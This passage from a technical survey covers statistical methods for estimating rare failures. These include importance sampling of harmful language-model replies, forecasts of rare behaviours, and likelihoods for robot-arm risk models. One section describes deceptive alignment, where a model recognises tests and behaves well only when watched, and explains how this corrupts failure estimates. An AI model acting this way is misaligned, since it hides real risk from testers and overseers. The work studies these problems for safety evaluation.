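where T controls how strongly the proposal favours high logits. This has the same form as Dawson and Fan's failure sampler, and it can take account of combinations of tokens.

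Wu and Hilton compared these with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the target token. Activations are the internal numbers from which the model calculates its logits. The main version records the activations from random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial activations. Suppose the model produces the target token only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is high once in 1,000 runs. About 66 first parts and 66 second parts are then high, so roughly 4,300 combinations produce the token, and the estimate is one in a million. The estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still tend to be high together, and then the true probability is greater.

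Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation. Adjusting each token separately worked better than MCMC on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, and the error measure Wu and Hilton used is infinite for those. They therefore rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that can handle zeros. The importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no input that produced them. Extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. When the measure penalised overestimates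 and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 50%.

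Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a cryptographic hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. For a real model, extrapolation relies on the rare activations following the same pattern as the common ones.

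### Many replies to one prompt

Language models usually choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to thousands of refusals and one harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

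These increases depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request. Here the density is available because a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Their proposal was the same model with its activations altered to make harmful replies more common. The weight of a reply is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

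This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become unstable in long replies. One remedy is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token. This limits only the ratio for each token, unlike Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which limits the weight of a whole run. With an equal mix, each ratio is at most 2, but the product over 20 tokens can reach about a million. A second remedy is to switch to the original model after the first part of the reply, so that all later ratios are 1. Angell and colleagues chose the settings for both remedies with the cross-entropy method.

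Their estimates matched those from random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This match is weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest harms, since a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only about once in the 10,000 reference replies. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for embeddings, which would place the two versions close together.

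### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a thousand prompts before a model receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst prompts will be in the larger set. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one reply shows the unwanted behaviour. With Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, they fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test:

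−log(−log Q(n)) = a + b × log n

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the formula predicts the same proportional shrinkage with every further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 2%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many distributions.

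Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

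Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses replies that give the same information in other words. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key term.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover users who change their prompts in response to the model's replies. It can also miss a separate failure mode. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that almost always triggers a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and results on the other prompts may not reveal the failure.

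### Agents that use tools

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose harmful actions, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions, but they caution that these answers may not reflect what the model would do in open-ended situations. Wu and Hilton say that the most worrying behaviour probably involves long outputs or interaction with the outside world, which their single-token experiments don't cover. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still in its infancy.

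For an agent that uses tools, the configuration includes everything the tools return during the run, such as emails, web pages and error messages. If the tester changes only how often different results appear, the weights work as they do for disturbances chosen step by step. The tester still needs a density for each email or web page, and a margin that measures how close the agent came to a harmful action.

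### Systems that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training. The same problem arises if a model can recognise a safety test.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of test tasks as tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.05%, and more runs only bring the estimate closer to that figure. A tester who runs 2,200 tasks has a 33% chance of seeing no failures. They would then claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.14%, when the rate in real tasks is about seven times as high.

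Importance weights can't correct this error. Whether a task looks like a test is another variable in the configuration, and the proposal has to cover the values that occur in real use. If every test contains the same giveaway, such as an obviously invented company name, the proposal never produces a configuration without it. The altered models of Angell and colleagues don't help either, because the weights correct the estimate back to the original model's behaviour on that prompt. If the original model behaves more carefully because the prompt looks like a test, the estimate reflects that behaviour.

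A tester can vary how realistic a task is, for example by using genuine documents in some runs and invented ones in others. If the agent fails more often with the genuine documents, the low failure rate with the invented ones is probably misleading. If there is no difference, the agent may be behaving consistently, or both versions may contain a sign of testing that the tester hasn't noticed.

As a more general approach, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The tester would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under this distribution, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. This would cover the missing inputs in principle, but realistic inputs might be extremely rare. In their much simpler setting, importance sampling often returned zero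 for the rarest tokens. An estimate of zero here could mean that the model is safe, or that the search never produced an input that the model treated as real use.

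## From test results to the likelihoods in a risk model

Once testers have estimated how often a system fails, its owners have to decide what to do about the failures. For this, safety engineers often use a risk model, which lists possible harmful events and gives each one a likelihood and an impact. Test results can supply the likelihoods, but a search for failures also produces numbers that are easy to mistake for them, such as the share of test runs that failed or the width of the range in which the system failed.

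### The RiskML proposal

Camilli and colleagues proposed a way to feed test results into a risk model of the robot arm. They extended RiskML, a modelling language from earlier work by Siena, Morandini and Susi (2014), in *Modelling Risks in Open Source Software Component Selection*, on the risks of relying on open-source software. The extended model has these main elements:

- A situation is a set of circumstances in which harm is possible, such as close interaction. Indicators show when it applies, for example that the human and the robot are in a shared space.
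- Domain features are the environment variables that make up a configuration, such as the light, the human's speed and the robot's speed.
- A risk event is a harmful change that the situation makes possible. Here it is insufficient distance between the human and the robot.
- A goal is something the risk event can damage, such as avoiding contact between human and robot.

The tests then supply the likelihood of the risk event:

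1. The engineer simulates the situation many times with different configurations.
2. A search algorithm uses the results to look for configurations that bring the human and the robot close together.
3. The results also update a distribution over the feature values, shifting it towards values that give small distances. Camilli and colleagues call this distribution the "infill sampling criterion", although the term usually means a score for ranking possible tests.
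4. Sensitivity analysis ranks the features by how strongly they affect the risk.
5. The engineer finds the distribution's highest-density region, which is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of it, such as 95%. The width of this region is the basis for the event's likelihood.

Camilli and colleagues explain the last step with the rule "the larger the intervals the higher the likelihood of risks", which they say holds loosely. Their paper sets out a vision and reports no experiment.

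### Why a wider interval doesn't mean a likelier event

The last step ignores how often operators move at each speed. Suppose their speeds in use follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and compare two arms that fail in different intervals:

| Speeds at which the arm fails | Width of the interval | Share of movements in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 2.2% |
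| 0.9 to 1.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 26% |

The first arm's failing interval is twice as wide as the second's, which suggests that the first arm is twice as likely to fail. In use, the second arm fails about 12 times as often as the first, because its narrower interval contains the most common speeds. Width would be a good guide if operators used all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s equally often, because the two intervals would then contain 20% and 10% of movements.

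The width also depends on how far the search has progressed. At the start, with a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 m/s, a 95% region is 1.9 m/s wide. If the search concentrates on speeds around 1.8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the region shrinks to 0.39 m/s, or to 0.20 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. Under the width rule, the event's estimated likelihood would fall as the search got better at finding failures, although the arm hadn't changed. Even for an arm that never fails, the search would concentrate on the speeds with the smallest distances, and the region would still have a nonzero width.

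Camilli and colleagues also include probability distributions of the feature values in the risk model and say that these help determine the likelihood. These may be the operating distribution p(x), which the calculation needs. But they also say that testing adapts the distributions, and simulated tests give no evidence of how fast operators move in real use.

### From intervals to decision trees

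*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021), a later article by much the same team, gets the likelihoods from a decision tree instead. The tester labels each simulated run as compliant or non-compliant and fits a tree that sorts the runs by a series of questions about the features. In its example, runs with light below 100 lux are very likely to be non-compliant, so the engineers can require better lighting. The tree's likelihoods then go back into the risk model.

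The share of failing runs in a branch is closer to what the risk model needs, but it still depends on where the search put its runs. Suppose the arm fails whenever the operator moves faster than 1.9 m/s, and one branch covers all speeds above 1.6 m/s. If the search put 80% of the runs in this branch above 1.9 m/s, the tree shows a failure rate of 80%. In use, only 6% of movements above 1.6 m/s exceed 1.9 m/s, so the true failure rate in the branch is 6%.

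The engineer also has to account for how often each branch occurs. Speeds above 1.6 m/s make up 2.3% of movements, and 6% of those fail, which gives a failure probability of 0.00135. This matches the normal example, because 1.9 m/s is three standard deviations above the mean. If the light falls below 100 lux in 0.1% of interactions, a branch for dark conditions with a true failure rate of 90% contributes 0.0009. Fast operators therefore cause more failures than darkness does, even though the dark branch has a much higher failure rate in the tree.

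### More failures or more kinds of failure

The team later tested the search step in a simulation of a collaborative robot. In *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, Adigun, Philip Huck and colleagues (2023) used metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods that repeatedly vary promising candidates, rather than importance sampling or Bayesian optimisation. They compared a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing with random search. Each algorithm ran 20 times, with 400 simulated scenarios per run, according to Felderer's slides on the work, *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*.

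All three methods found more failures than random search. The genetic algorithm found the most, but the failures from the other two formed more clusters. To check that the clusters were meaningful, the team compared which features best explained the failures in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanations typically differed by about 0.65 between clusters and 0.25 within them. The team concludes that choosing a search method by its number of failures alone "may be misleading".

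The number of failure clusters can't serve as a likelihood in a risk model, because clusters differ in how often their conditions occur. One cluster might contain hundreds of test failures in conditions that almost never occur, while another contains three in conditions that occur every day.

The team also ranked the features. Robot speed came first, followed by human speed and the robot's and the human's waiting times. Lighting mattered least, which Felderer takes as a sign that the vision system copes fairly well with changes in light. But the ranking is based on the scenarios that the algorithms generated, so lighting could matter more in a factory that is usually darker than those scenarios.

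### What the risk model can use

For each situation, a tester can give the engineer a failure probability with an interval, the distribution of configurations among failures in use, and a ranking of features based on that distribution.

To turn the failure probability into a rate, the engineer multiplies it by how often the situation occurs. If a factory has 50 close interactions a day and the failure probability is 0.00135, the expected number of events is

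50 × 0.00135 = 0.0675 per day

or one event in about 15 days. If the estimate comes from 1,000 importance sampling runs with a relative standard error of 5.8%, the 95% interval for the failure probability is 0.0012 to 0.0015, or one event every 13 to 17 days. This interval covers sampling error only. It doesn't cover errors in p(x) or in the simulator, or a failure mode that the tests missed.

The risk event here is insufficient distance, which doesn't always lead to contact. If 1 in 100 of these events ends in contact, contact happens about once in 1,480 days. The engineer needs separate evidence for that fraction, because the failure probability measures only how often the distance is too small.

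The distribution of configurations among failures shows where to look for a repair. To estimate it, the tester divides each failing run's importance weight by the total weight of all failing runs. Suppose one arm fails in both of the intervals from the earlier example. After weighting, 92% of its failures are between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. Without weighting, tests spread evenly over all speeds would put two-thirds of the failures between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s, wrongly suggesting that fast operators are the main problem.

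The tester can rank features by comparing their values among the weighted failures with their values in ordinary use. If 30% of the failures happen in dim light but only 5% of interactions do, an interaction in dim light is six times as likely to fail as the average interaction. If dim light accounts for 5% of both, an interaction in dim light is as likely to fail as the average one. Without the weights, the ranking partly reflects which features the search varied.

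### Updating a likelihood from plain runs

A risk model usually stays in use while testing continues, so the engineer needs a way to add new results. If the runs are independent draws from the operating distribution, a beta distribution makes this easy. It describes the tester's uncertainty about a probability and has two parameters, a and b. After f failures in n runs, the tester adds f to a and the n − f passes to b. The updated mean is

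(a + f) / (a + b + n)

A common starting point is a = b = 1, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Another is the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Here are the results for 1,000 runs:

| Failures | Starting distribution | Mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 0 | Jeffreys | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
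| 2 | Uniform | 0.0030 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | Jeffreys | 0.0025 | 0.0055 |

The first row matches the rule of thumb that n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability. With 50 close interactions a day, 1,000 passing runs are therefore still compatible with one event a week, so it would be a serious mistake to enter a likelihood of zero because no test failed.

These limits assume independent runs. Suppose the tester simulates 100 lighting set-ups ten times each, and all ten runs in a set-up give the same result. The 1,000 runs then contain only 100 independent results, so the upper limit after no failures is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

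### Updating from weighted runs

A tester can't enter importance sampling results into a beta distribution by counting failures, because the proposal makes failures more common than they are in use. The tester can instead work out how many plain runs would have given an equally precise estimate:

equivalent runs = P × (1 − P) / (standard error)²

For an estimate of 0.00135 with a relative standard error of 5.8%, this comes to about 218,000 runs, of which about 295 would fail. The tester adds 295 to a and the rest to b, and can later update the same distribution with results from plain runs.

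This conversion depends on the standard error being right. If the proposal has missed the second failure mode below −3, the weighted results still count as 218,000 runs, although the estimate is only half the true probability. Adding a few thousand plain runs later would hardly change the estimate. It is therefore safer to keep the weighted results separate until the tester has used other tests to look for missed modes.

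If none of the weighted runs fails, the 3/n rule doesn't apply directly, because the proposal may have left out part of the failure region. If a defensive mixture draws a share λ of the runs from p(x), each run fails with probability at least λ × P, so the 95% upper limit on P after n passing runs is about 3/(λ × n). With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs, the limit is 3%, ten times as high as for 1,000 plain runs.

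### Conservative Bayesian inference

When failures are rare, the starting distribution can strongly affect the result. In the table above, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper limit after no failures by more than a third. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that assessors can rarely justify a complete starting distribution and may only be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001", based on verification or on experience with similar systems.

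Infinitely many distributions fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever one gives the least support to the claim in question. Suppose the tester wants to claim that the arm's failure probability is at most 0.003. If no run fails, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at 0.001, the highest value the statement allows, and the other 10% just above 0.003, where a failing claim is hardest to detect. With g for the 0.001 goal, L for the claimed limit and θ for the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence in the claim after n passing runs is

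θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives the number of runs:

| Prior confidence that P is at most 0.001 | Passing runs needed to claim P is at most 0.003 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 370 |
| 50% | about 1,470 |
| 10% | about 2,570 |

The 3/n rule requires about 1,000 runs for the same limit. The conservative method therefore needs fewer runs than the 3/n rule when the prior evidence is strong, but more when it is weak. No number of passing runs can support a limit below 0.001, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below 0.001 the failure probability might be.

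Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, ordinary statistics requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Failures make the conservative method much stricter. If the target is 20% better than human drivers and 43 deaths occur during testing, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 6.4 billion for a uniform prior.

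Reliability can also be expressed as the chance that the system will get through its next uses without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that needs a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 passing tests are enough. They then keep only how much of that prior's probability lies in each of three ranges of failure probability, and assume the worst about the rest. The requirement rises to between 39,294 and 46,861 passing tests, depending on where they put the boundary between the upper two ranges. The uniform prior therefore requires fewer tests mostly because of details that the assessor may have no evidence for.

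One failure during testing raises the total to 9,229 tests with the uniform prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 with the conservative priors. For some partial beliefs, no number of later passes can make up for a single failure.

Both papers warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst case for an upper limit on the failure probability differs from the worst case for the expected failure rate, and substituting one for the other can give overly optimistic results. An engineer who needs both numbers for a risk model has to calculate the worst case for each. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from independence between runs can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated.

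Robotics researchers have already used conservative inference to estimate a model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it for the chance of a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state. Testers collect no data on these failures because even one would be unacceptable.

### Using a risk model to choose tests

A risk model can also inform the tests. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a bow-tie diagram to do this for a simulated self-driving car. A bow-tie diagram is a kind of risk model that follows a threat through a series of barriers to its consequence. In this one, the threats are vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path. Preventive barriers can keep a threat from becoming a dangerous event, and a last barrier can keep that event from ending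 in a collision.

A simplified example shows how the diagram gives a rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 10 hours, the preventive barrier fails one time in 50, and the last barrier fails one time in 20:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001 collisions per hour

The chance of at least one collision in t hours is 1 − e^(−rate × t), or about 1% for 100 hours. If a blurred camera makes the preventive barrier fail one time in five, the rate rises tenfold. Ramakrishna and colleagues estimated these effects from calibration scenes, so the predicted rate changed with rain, road type and the state of the sensors.

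They scored each scene by adding the average predicted collision rate to a penalty for running stop signs or red lights and for leaving the planned route. A scene counted as high-risk if its score exceeded 0.65, the 95th percentile of the calibration scenes. They tested two samplers that use this score. Random neighbourhood search picks random scenes until it finds a high-risk one, then samples nearby scenes. The other sampler uses Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. Each sampler generated 250 scenes:

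| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Total time | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 minutes | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 minutes | 31 |
| Halton sequence | 71% | 315 minutes | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 minutes | 38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 minutes | 15 |

Bayesian optimisation had the highest share of high-risk scenes but found the fewest per hour, because it took so long to choose each scene. It would compare better with the other methods if the simulator were slower.

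None of these percentages belongs in a risk model as a likelihood. Only 5% of the calibration scenes were above the threshold, compared with 66% of the randomly sampled scenes, so the tests covered much harsher conditions. The scores are also partly predictions from the bow-tie diagram. Actual violations were rare even in high-risk scenes, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to a well-trained controller and effective emergency braking. Random neighbourhood search produced the most scenes with violations, although Bayesian optimisation produced more high-risk scenes.

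The reasoning can also become circular. If the diagram overestimates the effect of rain, the search will choose many rainy scenes and score them as high-risk. Feeding those scores back into the diagram would appear to confirm the overestimate. The engineer should update the diagram with measured outcomes, such as how often emergency braking worked in the rain.

The high-risk scenes were still useful for improving the car. Ramakrishna and colleagues retrained the controller after adding 50 of them to its training data. On 80 scenes, including some where the car had failed before, the number with violations fell from 11 to 6. This is encouraging, but with so few violations the difference could be due to chance.

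### Dividing tests between situations

A tester with several situations to cover has to decide how many runs to give each one. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide driving into classes and estimate the total risk by adding up one term for each combination of class and critical event, such as a tyre blowout:

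share of use × likelihood of the event × severity / (2 + number of passing tests)

The factor 1/(2 + number of passing tests) is the mean of the beta distribution after that many passes, starting from a uniform prior. For a fixed number of tests, the total is smallest when each class's (number of tests + 2) is proportional to the square root of (share of use × likelihood × severity).

For the robot arm, suppose the tester has 1,000 runs to divide between speeds below and above 1.6 m/s, and failures in both ranges are equally severe. If all runs pass, the estimated risk per interaction is:

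| Allocation | Runs below 1.6 m/s | Runs above 1.6 m/s | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.0020 |
| In proportion to use | 977 | 23 | 0.0019 |
| Square-root rule | 869 | 131 | 0.0013 |

If a failure at high speed were ten times as severe, the square-root rule would give that range 325 runs. Unlike an adaptive search, the rule uses no margins and can't direct runs towards near misses, but it has the advantage of accounting for how common and how harmful each kind of failure is.

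The estimated risk also depends on how finely the tester divides the classes. A thousand passing runs in a single class give an estimated failure probability of about 0.1%. If the tester splits the same runs among ten equally common classes, the estimate rises to about 1%, because each class starts from its own uniform prior and has only 100 runs to update it.

Haensel and colleagues simulated vehicles that moved from one city to another, using street data from Chandigarh and Lübeck. They updated each class's share of use from the fleet's driving data and added tests for classes that had become more common. A fixed number of extra tests per round didn't always keep the estimated risk below their limit, so their best strategy added more tests whenever the estimate exceeded it.

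They report about 1.8 million initial tests for 200 classes and a risk limit of 0.0001 per demand on the software. That number is hard to reconcile with their formula. They assume one tyre blowout per 16,278 km and 200 demands per kilometre, which gives one blowout in about 3.3 million demands. Even if every blowout caused an accident, the risk would be only 0.0000003 per demand, so the formula would require no tests. The 1.8 million tests make sense if the limit applies to the chance of an accident once a tyre has blown out.

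## When the operating conditions, the simulator or the system change

A likelihood in a risk model can be wrong even if the tests went well. Operators may start moving faster, the real arm may not behave like the simulated one, or engineers may install new software. How much of the old evidence the tester can keep depends on which of these applies.

### Reweighting old runs to new operating conditions

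Suppose again that operators' speeds have a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and that the arm fails above 1.9 m/s, so the failure probability is 0.00135. If the factory then raises its production target and the mean speed rises by half a standard deviation, to 1.15 m/s, the failure probability rises to 0.0062. With 50 close interactions a day, the factory can expect a failure every 3 days instead of every 15.

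The arm itself hasn't changed, so the results of the old runs are still correct and only their weights are out of date. In the units of the normal example, the new operating distribution is centred at 0.5. For runs drawn from the proposal centred at 3, the weight changes from exp(4.5 − 3x) to

w(x) = exp(4.375 − 2.5x)

A failure at x = 3.2, for example, now has a weight of 0.027 instead of 0.0061. With the new weights, the same 1,000 runs estimate the new failure probability with a relative standard error of 5.3%, compared with 40% for 1,000 random runs under the new conditions.

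Reliability engineers also reweight runs to find which inputs matter most. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) keeps the failing configurations from one set of runs, changes the distribution of one input and recalculates the failure probability. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, call an input influential if changing its distribution greatly changes the failure probability. If a small shift in operators' speed affects that probability much more than a small shift in light does, the engineer should put more effort into measuring how fast operators move.

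A surrogate is even easier to reuse, because the operating distribution is used only at the end of the calculation. Moss and colleagues assumed a distribution of approach angles and distances for their runway detector, but note that historical flight data could give a more accurate one. Switching to it would need no new runs. However, their criteria favoured configurations that were common under the assumed distribution, so the surrogate may be less accurate where the new distribution differs.

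### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if the old runs include the failures that matter under the new conditions. Suppose the system also fails below −3, and the mean of p moves down by half a standard deviation instead of up. The probability of a failure above 3 falls to 0.00023, while the probability of one below −3 rises to 0.0062. The 1,000 runs centred at 3 almost certainly include no failures below −3. The reweighted estimate is therefore about 0.00023 with an apparent error of 6%, but the true failure probability is 28 times as high.

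Old random runs are also hard to reuse because they contain few failures. Reweighting 1,000 runs from the original p to the distribution centred at 0.5 gives a relative standard error of 87%, about twice that of 1,000 new random runs.

A wider operating distribution can give the weights infinite variance, a danger Owen warns about. For the proposal centred at 3, this happens when the standard deviation of p rises above about 1.41. Just above that limit the estimate is usually still close, but with a standard deviation of 3, about 12% of failures in use lie beyond the highest value that 1,000 runs typically reach.

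Reweighting old runs cannot make up for a condition that the tests left out. If every old run had normal factory lighting and the factory adds a night shift in dim light, the tester needs new runs in dim light.

### Reporting a range of operating distributions

Engineers often estimate p(x) from a small sample. Suppose they measured the operator's speed in 100 interactions and found a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The 95% interval for the mean is about 0.94 to 1.06 m/s, and for the standard deviation about 0.26 to 0.35 m/s. The tester can reweight the same 1,000 runs to each possibility:

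| Mean speed | Standard deviation | Failure probability | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.00135 | 15 days |
| 0.94 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.0007 | 29 days |
| 1.06 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.0026 | 8 days |
| 1.00 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.0003 | 74 days |
| 1.00 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.0051 | 4 days |

The sampling error is between 5% and 7% in every row, but the failure probability varies almost 20-fold. Measuring more operators would narrow this range, but more test runs would hardly change it. The normal distribution is also an assumption, and 100 measurements provide little evidence of how often operators exceed 1.9 m/s.

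The risk model should therefore record the range and the operating distribution that produced each end of it. If the model accepts only one number, the engineer can average the failure probabilities, weighting each by how plausible its distribution is. This average is usually higher than the central estimate. For example, if the mean speed is equally likely to be half a standard deviation higher or lower than expected, the average is 0.0032, more than twice the central estimate of 0.00135.

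Monitoring speeds also reveals a change much sooner than counting failures. After the mean speed rises to 1.15 m/s, the average speed over one day's 50 interactions would typically be 3.5 standard errors above the old mean, if the speeds are independent. The chance of even one failure that day is only 27%.

### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

To find out how far a simulator differs from reality, the tester can run some configurations in both. These paired runs can then correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

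corrected average = real average + β × (simulated average in the other runs − simulated average in the paired runs)

Suppose the tester makes 50 paired runs and 10,000 further simulated runs. In the paired runs, the average distance between the operator and the arm is 0.52 m in reality and 0.58 m in simulation. The other simulated runs average 0.60 m, which suggests that the 50 paired configurations were slightly more dangerous than usual. With β = 0.9, the corrected average is 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.54 m.

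If the tester draws both sets of runs from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. The choice of β affects only the variance. With n paired runs, k other simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the best β gives

variance = variance from n real runs alone × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k))

| Correlation | Variance compared with 50 real runs alone | Real runs needed for the same precision |
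|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 258 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 51 |

A weakly correlated simulator therefore adds almost nothing, however many times the tester runs it.

For a rare failure, 50 paired runs from ordinary use would probably include no failures at all, so the tester should draw them from a proposal that favours failures. Suppose the simulator puts the edge of the failure region at 3.1 and the real edge is at 3. Many cheap runs show that the simulated failure probability is 0.00097. The tester then makes 100 paired runs from the proposal centred at 3 and adds the average of

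w(x) × (real result − simulated result)

counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. About four of the 100 runs fall between 3 and 3.1, where only the real system fails. On average they add 0.00038, which brings the estimate to 0.00135. The relative standard error is 14%, compared with 18% for 100 real runs without the simulator. The correction would still miss a real failure mode that the paired runs never reach.

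### Using a cheap system to find failures in an expensive one

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use this kind of correction to choose tests. They want to find many different failures of an expensive target system with the help of a cheaper proxy. They tried four pairs:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Open-loop playback of recorded driving | Closed-loop simulation |
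| Picking up a can (SIMPLER) | Simulated scene | Simulated scene with more visual noise |
| Walking at a commanded speed | Simulated four-legged robot | Real Unitree Go2 robot |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of images | Real camera images |

The method fits a surrogate model to the target results so far and uses proxy results to adjust the model's predictions. It shortlists configurations unlike those already tested, keeps the ones predicted to fail, and spreads each batch over different clusters.

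On the driving task, 32% of the configurations the new method tested were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS and 21% to 23% for random sampling. On the real robot, the new method's rate was 60% and BAMS's was 50%, but with only 30 tests per run and two repetitions, this difference could be due to chance. The new method also found severe failures that BAMS missed. According to the abstract, the method finds up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but on these two tasks it found about a fifth more than BAMS.

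The proxy helped when it resembled the target. On the camera images, where their correlation was about 0.5, 24% of tests found failures with the proxy, compared with 14% when the team replaced the proxy results with extra surrogate predictions. On the driving task, where the correlation was only about 0.15, the method found slightly more failures without the proxy (35% compared with 32%), but those failures were less varied.

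A risk model can't use these results as corrected likelihoods, because the correction combines proxy results with the surrogate's predictions of the target, not with real target results. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the surrogate's bias.

A real test can also differ from real use. The four-legged robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and it failed at high speeds because its obstacle avoidance stopped it when it came close to a box. In a larger space, it might have followed the same commands.

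### Testing after a repair

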